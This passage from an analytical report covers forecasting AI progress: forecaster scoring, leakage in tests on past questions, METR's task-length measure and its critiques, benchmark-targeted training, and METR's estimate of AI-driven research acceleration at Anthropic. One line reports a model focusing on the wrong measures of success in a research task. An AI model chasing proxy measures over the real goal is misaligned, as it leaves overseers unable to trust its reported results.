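With a correlation of 0.5, the 50 states provide hardly more information in a single round than the ten AI questions. The hub's advantage is then that it holds a round every week. The weekly figures overstate that advantage, because a forecaster who is wrong about a wave this week will probably be wrong about it next week too. But even if only one week in four provided new information, the hub would need less than three years, compared with 36 for the AI questions.

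Luck matters even more at the top of a long ranking. If 421 equally skilled people each had an even chance of beating a typical rival on each of ten questions, four or five of them would still win at least nine. Correlated questions also reward one-sided forecasts. A forecaster who answers every question as if AI progress will be very fast will rank near the top in a fast year and near the bottom in a slow one, while a careful forecaster who allows for both will rarely come first. Cotra's third place among 421 is some evidence of skill because she already had an established reputation, and forecasters who were known beforehand are no more likely than others to finish high by luck.

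Sempere describes how a short record can make the worse forecaster look better. If a catastrophe has a 2% chance each year, someone who says 2% will usually have a worse record than someone who says zero until the catastrophe happens, which takes 50 years on average.

### Leakage in tests on past questions

Researchers can avoid waiting for outcomes by testing forecasters on past questions. They often do this with language models, which can answer thousands of old questions in a day. The test is valid only if the model has no information from after the supposed forecast date. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows that this is hard to ensure, because such information can leak in several ways.

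- **The choice of questions.** A test can only include questions that already have answers. Suppose it asks whether Sudan will have a civil war before 2036. If the answer were no, nobody could know it yet, so the answer must be yes. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published data set had this flaw, and at least 10% in another.
- **Questions written from news reports.** News reports mostly cover things that happened. One data set asked whether a body would turn up in a trash can on a particular street in Detroit, which nobody would have asked beforehand. Simple programs that exploited such clues got over 80% of its yes-or-no questions right.
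- **Searches.** Some models look things up, with a search engine set to return only pages from before a given date. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a limit of December 2018 and got prominent results on the city's virology institute, which became famous only with COVID-19.
- **Training data.** A model may know about events after its stated cutoff date. It may also have read human forecasts of the same question, in which case matching the human forecasters may only mean copying them.

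The same problem affects people who design forecasting methods. Anyone who now tests a method on the 2021 MATH question knows that the score jumped and will tend to prefer methods that allow for jumps. The designers of the flu model ARGO had similar hindsight.

The safe solution is to ask only about events that have not yet happened. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) tests AI systems this way, with a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions. The researchers then have to wait for the answers, as the hubs did.

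### Has trend extrapolation beaten expert judgement?

The best direct evidence comes from FRI's tournament, which compared forecasters with two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Individual forecasters, both experts and superforecasters, failed to beat either rule. The median of their forecasts was much more accurate, and there was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule. Most of the 38 questions were not about AI, and FRI explains that the rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not occur. The no-change rule would have done very badly on the MATH benchmark.

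The 2025 survey gives some support to trend extrapolation on AI questions. Epoch AI thinks forecasters underestimated Cybench scores partly because they judged how hard the tasks seemed instead of extending the existing trend. The analyst who wrote its report also relied on difficulty for FrontierMath, but he overestimated the scores. He had expected them to be clearly above 50%, and the outcome was 40.7%.

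FRI's panel in spring 2026 also expected progress to slow sharply. The median expert gave a 50% chance that a system would manage eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028. According to Sarma and colleagues, METR's 50% time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. If the 80% horizon grows at the same rate, it will go from 3.1 hours to eight in under ten months, by early 2027. The panel may be right, but it was predicting a break in the trend, and earlier forecasts in this record had mostly been too low.

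The evidence against extrapolation is also substantial. If Cotra's March assessment is right, her trend for 2026 was too slow even after she adjusted it upward. In spring 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that AI coding had progressed faster over the previous three to five months than the group had expected. A revenue forecast that extended growth of two or three times a year was far too low.

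*What AI can currently do is not the story* (Erdil, 2025) argues that trends work for tasks AI can already do to some extent, but mislead for tasks it cannot yet do. In 2016 Andrew Ng published a table of what AI could and could not do that left out programming, mathematics and answering general questions, which were among AI's most important abilities by 2025. Results on MATH and FrontierMath fit Erdil's argument, since systems scored 7% on MATH before the jump and a single model raised the FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%. Erdil proposes estimating how hard a task is from the computing power and data the human brain needs to learn it, though this gives only a very rough answer. He puts the chance of human-level AI by 2030 at 10% or more, a forecast that no one can score yet.

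A trend on a benchmark may also fail to describe ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths inferred from models' benchmark results with those that OpenAI and Google measured in their own research work. At 80% success, the inferred lengths were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The companies' tasks are messier than METR's, so METR's trend could still be accurate for its own tasks. But a planner who used that trend to predict AI's share of research work would have been badly wrong.

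## Measuring AI progress by task length, 2025 to 2026

Naam criticized forecasts that extend the trend in METR's time horizons. METR devised this measure because scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in subjects from chemistry to law, the best system scored 13.4% when the test came out, and a later one scored 44.7%. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that the test is harder than MMLU but that it is difficult to say by how much. Forecasters therefore can't combine scores from the two tests into one long record.

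In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa, West and colleagues at METR proposed comparing AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in human working time. They estimated that the best systems of early 2025 succeeded about half the time on tasks that take a person 50 minutes, and that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Many forecasters have since extended the trend, so any errors in how METR converts test results into working time also affect their forecasts.

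### How METR gets from test results to hours

The version of the test that METR used for most of 2026 has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each has written instructions and a program that checks the result. To find out how long a task takes, METR pays skilled professionals to do it as quickly as they can, then averages the successful times using the geometric mean, which gives less influence to one very slow attempt. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two Berkeley statisticians, reports that people typically made about four attempts per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate.

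An AI system then attempts each task, usually six to eight times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. If *t* is the time a person needs, the system's chance of success is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon, because a task of length *h* gives a chance of one half. The number β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates both numbers separately for each system. Setting *p* to 80% and solving for *t* gives the 80% horizon:

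$$t_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

Suppose that two systems both have a 50% horizon of ten hours.

| Task length | Chance of success, β = 0.6 | Chance of success, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 95% | 99% |
| 1 hour | 80% | 91% |
| 10 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours | 30% | 20% |

The 80% horizon is one hour for the first system and two and a half hours for the second.

A ten-hour horizon refers to the time a person would need, and the system usually finishes several times faster. The system's chance of success also varies among ten-hour tasks, rather than being even on each one. METR's web page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the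 rest. The people METR timed were new to the material, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. An employee who knew the project might need much less time.

METR plots the logarithm of each leading system's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on that scale means the horizon grows by the same factor each year. That factor is 3.3 if the horizon doubles every seven months and 8 if it doubles every four.

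### Few long tasks and a rigid curve

A system's 50% horizon depends most on tasks near the limit of its ability, and METR has few long ones. It put only five of the 228 tasks at 16 hours or more, so each makes up a fifth of the evidence at that length. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the measure, argued that about 14 tasks drove the results for the leading systems at the time. It also argued that once METR assumes a logistic curve, a new model that solves one more task will almost certainly continue the trend. This second claim seems too strong. The fit doesn't use release dates, as Nguyen and Fithian note, so nothing in it forces new models to solve more tasks at a steady rate.

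In a March 2026 research note, METR tested how much the results depended on the method. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest horizon at about 12 hours, was the most sensitive because few tasks were hard enough for it.

One test counted Opus 4.6 as succeeding on every task shorter than 15 minutes, which was better than its real performance. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon, which lies nearer the easy tasks, almost doubled to over two hours. The fitted curve has a fixed shape, so a few failures on very easy tasks make it slope gently and reach 50% at a longer task length. Removing those failures made the curve steeper.

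METR then tried other curves. For recent systems, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. To compare the curves, METR fitted each one without a group of related tasks and checked how well it predicted the results on that group. The curve that predicted best had the same slope for every system. Estimating a separate slope for each system had mildly overfitted the data.

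METR had also found a mistake in its code. A penalty on steep curves, a technique called regularisation, made every curve slightly too shallow. When METR corrected this on 3 March, the 50% horizons of recent systems fell by up to 20%, and those of older systems changed less. Anyone forecasting from the February figures now had a different starting point, as flu forecasters do when the CDC revises its data.

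About 15% of the tasks are public, so a company could in principle have trained its models on them. METR repeated the analysis with only the private tasks. Most systems' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Much of the drop came from removing RE-Bench, a set of machine learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor. On two of them, the success rate rose from 25% to 86% and 100%. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and Opus 4.6 also does very well on other problems of this type. METR explains that a handful of tasks can change the result a lot. That seems right, but it means the original 12-hour estimate is just as sensitive to a few tasks.

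### Errors in the human times

METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings fall within a factor of about three of the task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. Because of these errors, the tasks rated longest tend to be overestimated. If many tasks take eight hours, some will be measured at three hours by chance and some at 20, and the ones at 20 will be among the longest in the collection. METR thinks this inflates the horizons of the best systems. Correcting for it might lower them by 30%, though METR can't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

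In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous author ErnestScribbler (2026) found an error in the opposite direction. METR averages only the successful human attempts. People who gave up or got the wrong answer would have needed longer, so the recorded times are too short. Including the failed attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. The two corrections would partly cancel out.

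The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this reanalysis, because most of these errors affect old and new systems alike. If the people METR timed all took twice as long as a typical expert, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but it would still double in the same number of months. An error would change the doubling time only if it grew or shrank with task length. ErnestScribbler raises one possibility that the public data can't test, which is that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people. In that case, the long tasks would look too short, and the true growth would be faster than measured.

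The 80% horizon is weaker evidence than the 50% one. In a January 2026 list of the method's limitations, METR (2026) warns that the two are not fully independent. The fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a system that gets better at very long tasks can end up with a shorter 80% horizon. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, another reanalysis, estimates that METR's 80% figures are off by about a factor of ten, much more than the factor of two in METR's own tests.

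### From three minutes to thirty

METR's equation assumes that multiplying the time a task takes a person by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks would then be as big an advance as going from 30 minutes to five hours. Nguyen and Fithian tested this assumption by fitting one flexible curve to the results of 26 AI systems, to estimate from the data how difficulty rises with length.

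Task difficulty hardly rose with length between 2 and 30 minutes, and rose fairly steadily elsewhere, so a small improvement could raise a system's horizon from 4 minutes to 15. Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than the same-slope version of METR's method on all 12 measures they used. Much of the gain came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for some of those the new horizon estimate fell outside METR's 95% interval.

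They also found that when a system attempted the same task repeatedly, its attempts all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time, compared with about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Eight attempts at one task therefore give much less information than one attempt at each of eight tasks, just as nine US regions in one winter gave Google's engineers less information than nine winters would have.

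These findings barely change the recent trend. The flat stretch affects systems such as GPT-4, which had a horizon of about four minutes, and the leading systems passed it long ago. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They calculated an ability score for each system that doesn't depend on hours, and the scores were almost identical to METR's estimates after rescaling. So METR seems to have measured something consistent, even if the conversion into hours is faulty in places. Nguyen and Fithian are concerned about longer tasks, where the relation between time and difficulty may flatten or steepen again. METR's equation would not reveal such a change.

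### Exponential, faster or levelling off

Even perfect data on past systems would not settle which curve to extend. Kwa and colleagues compared an exponential with a straight line and a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity on a definite date. For systems released between early 2019 and March 2025, the exponential fit best by a wide margin.

METR rejects a logistic trend, which would level off at a ceiling, because it has seen no sign of slowing. It adds that the early part of such a curve gives almost no information about its ceiling, as COVID-19 forecasters found in spring 2020. This lack of information is a good reason not to estimate a ceiling, but it isn't evidence that there is none.

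The dispute over faster growth is harder to settle. Suppose one horizon doubles every four months, while another takes four months for its first doubling and 10% less time for each one after that. The second horizon's doublings take 4, 3.6, 3.24 months and so on. These add up to 40 months, at which point the second horizon is infinite.

| Months from now | Doubling every four months | Each doubling 10% quicker |
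|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 times longer | 10 times longer |
| 24 | 64 times | about 420 times |
| 36 | 512 times | about 3.8 million times |

METR's uncertainty intervals for a single system's task length often extend a factor of two in both directions, so a year of data could not distinguish eightfold growth from tenfold growth. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* found this problem in the actual results, where four growth curves fit the data almost equally well but gave very different forecasts.

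Supporters of the faster curve therefore rely mostly on other arguments. AI Futures Project argues that a system better than people at everything should be able to handle projects of any length, so its horizon would have to become infinite at some point. But METR scores a system by whether it succeeds, not by whether it does better than people, so a system far ahead of people would still have a finite horizon if it failed some very long tasks. Other researchers think the measured horizons give the faster curve almost no support. Since the data can't decide the question, a forecaster who uses the faster curve should state the argument for it separately and give it a probability.

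*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, predicted that growth in task length would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a sizable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). METR's results showed no slowdown as of November 2026.

### New tasks and a six-month gap

METR has had to replace parts of its test because AI systems became too capable for it. Most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In January 2026 METR introduced Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks and removed flawed ones. The estimated trend also became faster, with task length doubling about every four months.

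This changed the measuring instrument, so part of the speed-up could have come from the new tasks. But the original paper had already suggested, based on only six systems, that growth might have sped up in 2024 to a doubling every three to five months. The new tasks therefore can't be the whole explanation. METR also left the original series on its website, with systems up to November 2025, so anyone can compare the same system's results in both versions. Google's mislabelled files made that check much harder with Flu Trends.

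Version 1.1 could measure the best systems for about four months. On 8 May METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A 50% horizon is the task length at which a system starts to fail more often than it succeeds, and there were hardly any tasks that the best systems failed more often than not.

In June, METR (2026) used 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to find an upper limit for the next model, Mythos 5, but could not because the model solved too many of them, including some that no public model had solved before. METR thought the results were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, though it relied partly on evidence from Anthropic. It also saw Mythos 5 misread subtle instructions and focus on the wrong measures of success in an open-ended research task.

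METR published no new time horizons for about six months after Mythos Preview. As of that summer, it had none for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. METR has never promised to test every model, and a test takes at least one to two weeks, but the main problem was that its tasks had become too easy to measure the newest models. Forecasters lost their measure while AI was advancing quickly, as the CDC's forecasting hub lost its own when hospital reporting lapsed in 2024.

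On 20 November Kinniment and colleagues published METR's replacement, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays the main results from the news site The Information. Recent systems, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, which is a tenfold increase in a year.

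A working week is longer than any task in version 1.1, where the longest was under 30 hours, so the new figure depends on the new tasks. For many of these, METR estimated how long people would need instead of timing people. METR found such estimates less accurate than timings when it compared the two. If difficulty rises unusually slowly or quickly with length in this range, as Nguyen and Fithian warned it might, the horizon will be misleading, but nobody yet knows by how much.

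The change of tasks also affects how to score forecasts. If a working week means 40 hours at 50% success, the November result is at the top of the range Cotra gave in January and well below the 100 hours she expected in March. But METR changed the tasks in November, after she had made both forecasts, so some of the difference may come from the new tasks.

Most of the evidence for the trend also comes from one organisation, METR. Nguyen and Fithian, ErnestScribbler and the comparison of four growth curves all reanalysed METR's test results. Their agreement shows that METR's calculations are sound, but reanalysing the same results could not reveal a problem with the choice of tasks. METR has found similar exponential growth in other fields, such as mathematics and computer use, though the horizons differed greatly between fields.

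### Tasks that a program cannot mark

A program could check the answers to METR's original tasks. Companies can use the same kind of check to train their models, which may be why AI has advanced so quickly in coding and mathematics. Success is harder to define in work such as choosing a research direction, and it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

The November update included some tasks of this kind. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, AI systems designed new tests of AI for METR's researchers to grade, and the researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, AI systems did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

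METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" for the best models a year earlier. Faisal gives a less favourable account, in which no model cleared the bar on work that depends on judgement. A rating by a few experts is much coarser than a success rate over 228 tasks, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on work that depends on judgement to remain hard to establish. So a forecaster can't simply apply the 3.6-month doubling time to it.

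### Work inside the companies

Two OpenAI reports on its own research work give very different impressions of what its systems can do. *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced an automated "research intern" able to carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The second *Research acceleration* report (2026), published in November, estimated that OpenAI's agents had completed, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October. Both can be true, because a system can finish some tasks that take several days and still fail about half of those that take a few hours. But the September claim was much less informative because it gave no success rate.

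Performance also varies widely around the average, depending on the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that AI agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time on complex code for running models.

Naam's ratios of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google compare the companies' internal figures with what METR's trend implies for the models each company used. He also estimated that the best systems had a horizon of 26.7 hours on 1 September, which was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes.

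The figure of 26.7 hours looks too high. METR's November result, a 50% horizon of about a working week, would give an 80% horizon of roughly 4 hours if β is 0.6 and 10 hours if β is 1. Those are 20 and 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, so the ratio of 33 is plausible and the ratio of 133 probably isn't.

Naam records three objections to his comparison. One is that his measure of ability may be unsuitable. He estimated horizons by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, into hours. The conversion is least reliable for the strongest systems, because METR had so few tasks long enough to test them. This makes the exact ratios less certain, but the conversion error would have to be enormous to remove a 33-fold gap.

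Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Naam used little or no Anthropic data because the company has published much less about its internal work. Anthropic also made METR remove the strongest evidence from a report on the subject, so outsiders can't rule the objection out. But the evidence on Anthropic's public models doesn't support it. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and five other models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees.

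The objection about impossible tasks may matter most. Some requests in a real company can't succeed with any agent, because the agent lacks access to a file or the instructions are wrong. If 15% of tasks of every length are impossible, an agent must succeed on 94% of the possible ones to succeed on 80% overall (0.80 ÷ 0.85). With β equal to 1, its 80% horizon is then a sixteenth of its 50% horizon on possible tasks, instead of a quarter. The measured 80% horizon is four times shorter, although the agent is no less able. If 21% of tasks were impossible, the agent would have no 80% horizon at all. METR's tests should contain few impossible tasks, because METR designed its tasks to be self-contained and clearly specified. Part of the gap could therefore come from faulty requests, but a manager deciding what to hand over to AI has to deal with faulty requests too.

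Naam also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. OpenAI's other figures give a different impression. Success on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. In METR's equation, the odds of success on a task of fixed length are (*h*/*t*)^β, so

$$\frac{h_{\text{Oct}}}{h_{\text{Mar}}} = \left(\frac{0.46/0.54}{0.23/0.77}\right)^{1/\beta} \approx 2.85^{1/\beta}$$

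If β is 1, the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.9 in seven months, doubling every 4.6 months. If β is 0.6, it grew by a factor of 5.7, doubling every 2.8 months. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months is between the two. This is a rough calculation from one range of task lengths, and researchers may have changed which tasks they gave the agents. Still, growth in the 50% horizon is probably a better guide to whether company work is following METR's trend than growth in the 80% horizon, which is very sensitive to failures on short or impossible tasks.

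### The errors in months of progress

Each error affects a forecast by shifting the predicted date. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, an estimate of twice the true horizon makes the forecast 3.6 months too early.

| Source of error | Possible effect on the 50% horizon | Shift in dates |
|---|---|---|
| A different curve | up to 35% lower | 2 months |
| Private tasks only (Opus 4.6) | 40% lower | 3 months |
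| Noise in human times | about 30% lower, possibly 60% | 2 to 5 months |
| Counting failed human attempts | 28–47% higher | 1 to 2 months |
| People timed were systematically fast or slow | 2.3 times either way | 4 months |
| Company work instead of METR's tasks | 33 times lower (at 80% success) | 18 months |

The steady exponential growth on software tasks with checkable answers has held up in every test of the calculations so far. The doubling time is more reliable than the number of hours for any one system, which is uncertain by about a factor of two, and by more for the newest systems and at 80% success. The data do not show whether growth will stay exponential, and there is no comparable trend for work that depends on judgement. The 18-month figure in the last row is based on the assumption that the gap between METR's tasks and company work stays the same size, and the only evidence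 on that is a few months of internal figures from two companies.

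## Feedback in AI progress, 2025 to 2026

A curve fitted to past AI results gives good forecasts only if whatever drove past progress keeps working in the same way, and feedback can change that. In disease forecasting, feedback arose when a search engine altered the data it supplied, when people reacted to forecasts, and when infections left people immune. AI has a counterpart to each. Reactions and past growth tend to slow epidemics, but in AI they can also speed up progress.

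### Benchmarks as training targets

Developers improve a model by giving it practice tasks and adjusting it according to how well it does. They can write tasks for any skill they choose, and they can see from a public benchmark which skills outsiders measure. Even if they never train on the benchmark's own tasks, practice on similar ones will raise the model's score more than its ability at other work.

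METR's time horizons offer some evidence that this happens. Descriptions of many of the tasks are public, and *How to game the METR plot* found that most of those lasting 1.5 to 3.5 hours were cybersecurity contests and machine learning problems. A company that wanted a longer horizon could generate similar problems or buy them from firms that supply training data. OpenAI has said that it targets these skills in its Codex coding models.

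The same critic suspects that Anthropic's training choices once had the opposite effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours, but none of the six that take two to four hours. Most of those six came from cybersecurity contests, and Anthropic may have avoided training the model to hack because the skill is dangerous. If so, the model's 59-minute horizon partly reflected a safety decision. Six tasks are too few to show this, but one of METR's researchers replied that the small number and narrow range of tasks were among the main reasons people misread the measure.

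Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports a much larger effect. On software tasks that are easy and cheap to check, the 50% time horizon seemed to be about 20 times as long as on METR's tasks. The author had expected it to be about four times as long. The gap fits the idea that progress is fastest where a program can grade the AI's practice. But an AI agent can also test its own work on such tasks while doing them, which would help even without special training.

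The usual reply is that developers train on these skills because customers want them. The critic of METR's plot accepts this and does not accuse any company of gaming the test. Sales also support the reply, since companies would struggle to sell so much if their models were only good at tests. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* found that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of eight times in early 2026.

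A model that has practised on coding problems really is better at coding, whereas Google Flu Trends' estimates could rise without any increase in flu if search suggestions led healthy people to look it up. The error in forecasting AI comes from applying the benchmark's trend to work that nobody has trained the model to do. Suppose the time horizon doubles every four months on the kinds of task developers train on, and every seven months on other kinds. After two years, the first has grown 64 times and the second about 11 times. A forecaster who used the benchmark's trend for all work would overestimate growth on the other tasks by a factor of about six, although every measurement was correct.

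### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

AI systems now write code and run experiments for the people who build their successors. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, though AI cannot yet design its own successor. Progress has not necessarily sped up by the same factor. According to a discussion of Kwa's analysis of this figure, if half of the work is not coding, and extra code cannot replace it, even instant coding would at most double what a team gets done.

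*Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which METR published on 5 November 2026, estimates the effect on progress itself. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They studied Anthropic's records of benchmark scores, training compute (the computing power used to train models), staff numbers and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models.

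The main published measure is AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how quickly the scores of Anthropic's best models rose before and after October 2025. It included models the company never released, and dated them from when most employees could use them. The table's figures come from Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

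| Analysis | Pace since October 2025, relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main analysis | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval, allowing for uncertainty in each model's score | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgement of most of the METR team | about 2; they would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3 |

The overall judgement also draws on non-public evidence. It covers only well-specified tasks, for the same reasons that limit time horizons.

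The figure could be too high. Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow just before October 2025, which would make normal progress afterwards look like a speed-up. METR gives two possible reasons why including other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or it may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. The benchmarks are also close to saturation, so they measure the newest models poorly.

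A single jump can look like lasting acceleration. Epoch AI found that three of its four measures of AI ability had sped up, and attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. If that was a one-time improvement, growth could return to its old pace. Zinner (2026), in *Better Models, Better Tools, or a Positive Feedback Loop?*, notes that Anthropic's reports had suggested a one-time jump with Claude Mythos Preview. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks this view was defensible for the public models, but that the newer internal models rule it out. Adding them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9.

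### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It thinks factors other than AI mattered a good deal in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%. METR calls this judgement substantially uncertain, and Anthropic's staff disagreed among themselves. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

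In informal Slack polls, employees voting with emoji reported that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR gave these polls little weight. In a May review, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and question framing. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic to disclose the survey question and how long people had spent on it.

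In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) explains in three steps why a twofold speed-up in progress nonetheless requires a much larger speed-up in research work. She works at METR but did not work on the assessment or see the redacted parts.

1. AI progress comes from more training compute and from better software. If each supplied half of earlier progress, and compute kept its old pace, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total, since 0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2. If software had supplied two-thirds, it would have to improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
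2. Better software takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and compute has not sped up, research work must rise by the square of the software speed-up, which is four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the requirement grows. Cotra's rough guess for today is ten times.

Ten is close to the 12 from the Slack polls, but the agreement is weak support because the second step depends on the weights assumed for researchers' work and compute. If researchers' work counted for two-thirds and compute for one-third, the range would be about three to five times instead of four to nine. With the weights reversed, it would be eight to 27.

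### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could list the evidence it had seen, including estimates of progress in algorithms, intermediate measures of performance, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts, but not its contents. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers speed up. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

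Anthropic could also refuse requests for data, and midway through, it dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed that one team member had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. METR added that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

The redactions resemble Google's secrecy about its 45 flu queries, but they make it even harder for outsiders to judge the result. Anyone could compare Flu Trends with the CDC's figures a week or two later, but there will be no official figure for the speed of AI research, so an error in METR's judgement could last for years.

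Public information can also lag behind what a company knows. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic stated that AI was making its research faster, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa describes a private version in which the company thought it plausible that the speed-up had already passed two, and METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

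### Three stages of the loop

METR estimated how fast AI progress is now. To examine the separate question of whether progress will keep accelerating, Tom Davidson (2026) divides the feedback loop into three stages in *Updates from METR report*.

1. Better AI does more research work.
2. More research work increases total research effort, which also depends on compute.
3. More research effort produces better AI.

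The stages can be put into one calculation. Suppose that each doubling of AI ability brings *a* doublings of research work, each doubling of research work brings *b* doublings of total effort, and each doubling of all the effort spent so far brings *c* doublings of ability. With compute fixed, progress accelerates if

$$a \times b \times c > 1$$

and slows down if the product is below 1. With *a* = 3, *b* = 0.5 and *c* = 0.8, the product is 1.2 and progress accelerates. If a shortage of compute cuts *b* to 0.25, the product is 0.6 and progress slows, although the AI is just as useful to researchers as before.

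This product is somewhat like the number of people each case infects in an epidemic, which falls as people become immune. The product for AI could also fall as compute runs short or ideas get harder to find, or it could rise if each new generation of AI takes on more of the work.

Davidson thinks METR's findings greatly strengthen the case for the first stage, since a moderate gain in ability brought a large increase in research work. He raised his estimate of the third stage only a little. Some recent progress, such as that from reinforcement learning, came more easily than expected, so a given amount of effort may achieve more than he had thought.

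Compute matters most at the second stage, where researchers may have ten times as many ideas but lack the compute to test them. Some economists have argued that this limit is strict, so that faster research work would make little difference without faster growth in compute. A twofold speed-up without that growth is evidence against their view, but the limit could still matter later, which Davidson always thought more plausible. Some new algorithms may also work only in larger training runs, in which case progress would slow if companies could not keep enlarging those runs. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding.

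Davidson concludes that AI is likely to automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but he is unsure whether progress would then keep accelerating. Even without a self-sustaining loop, he expects full automation to make progress two to three times faster.

### The AI Futures Project moves its forecast to 2027

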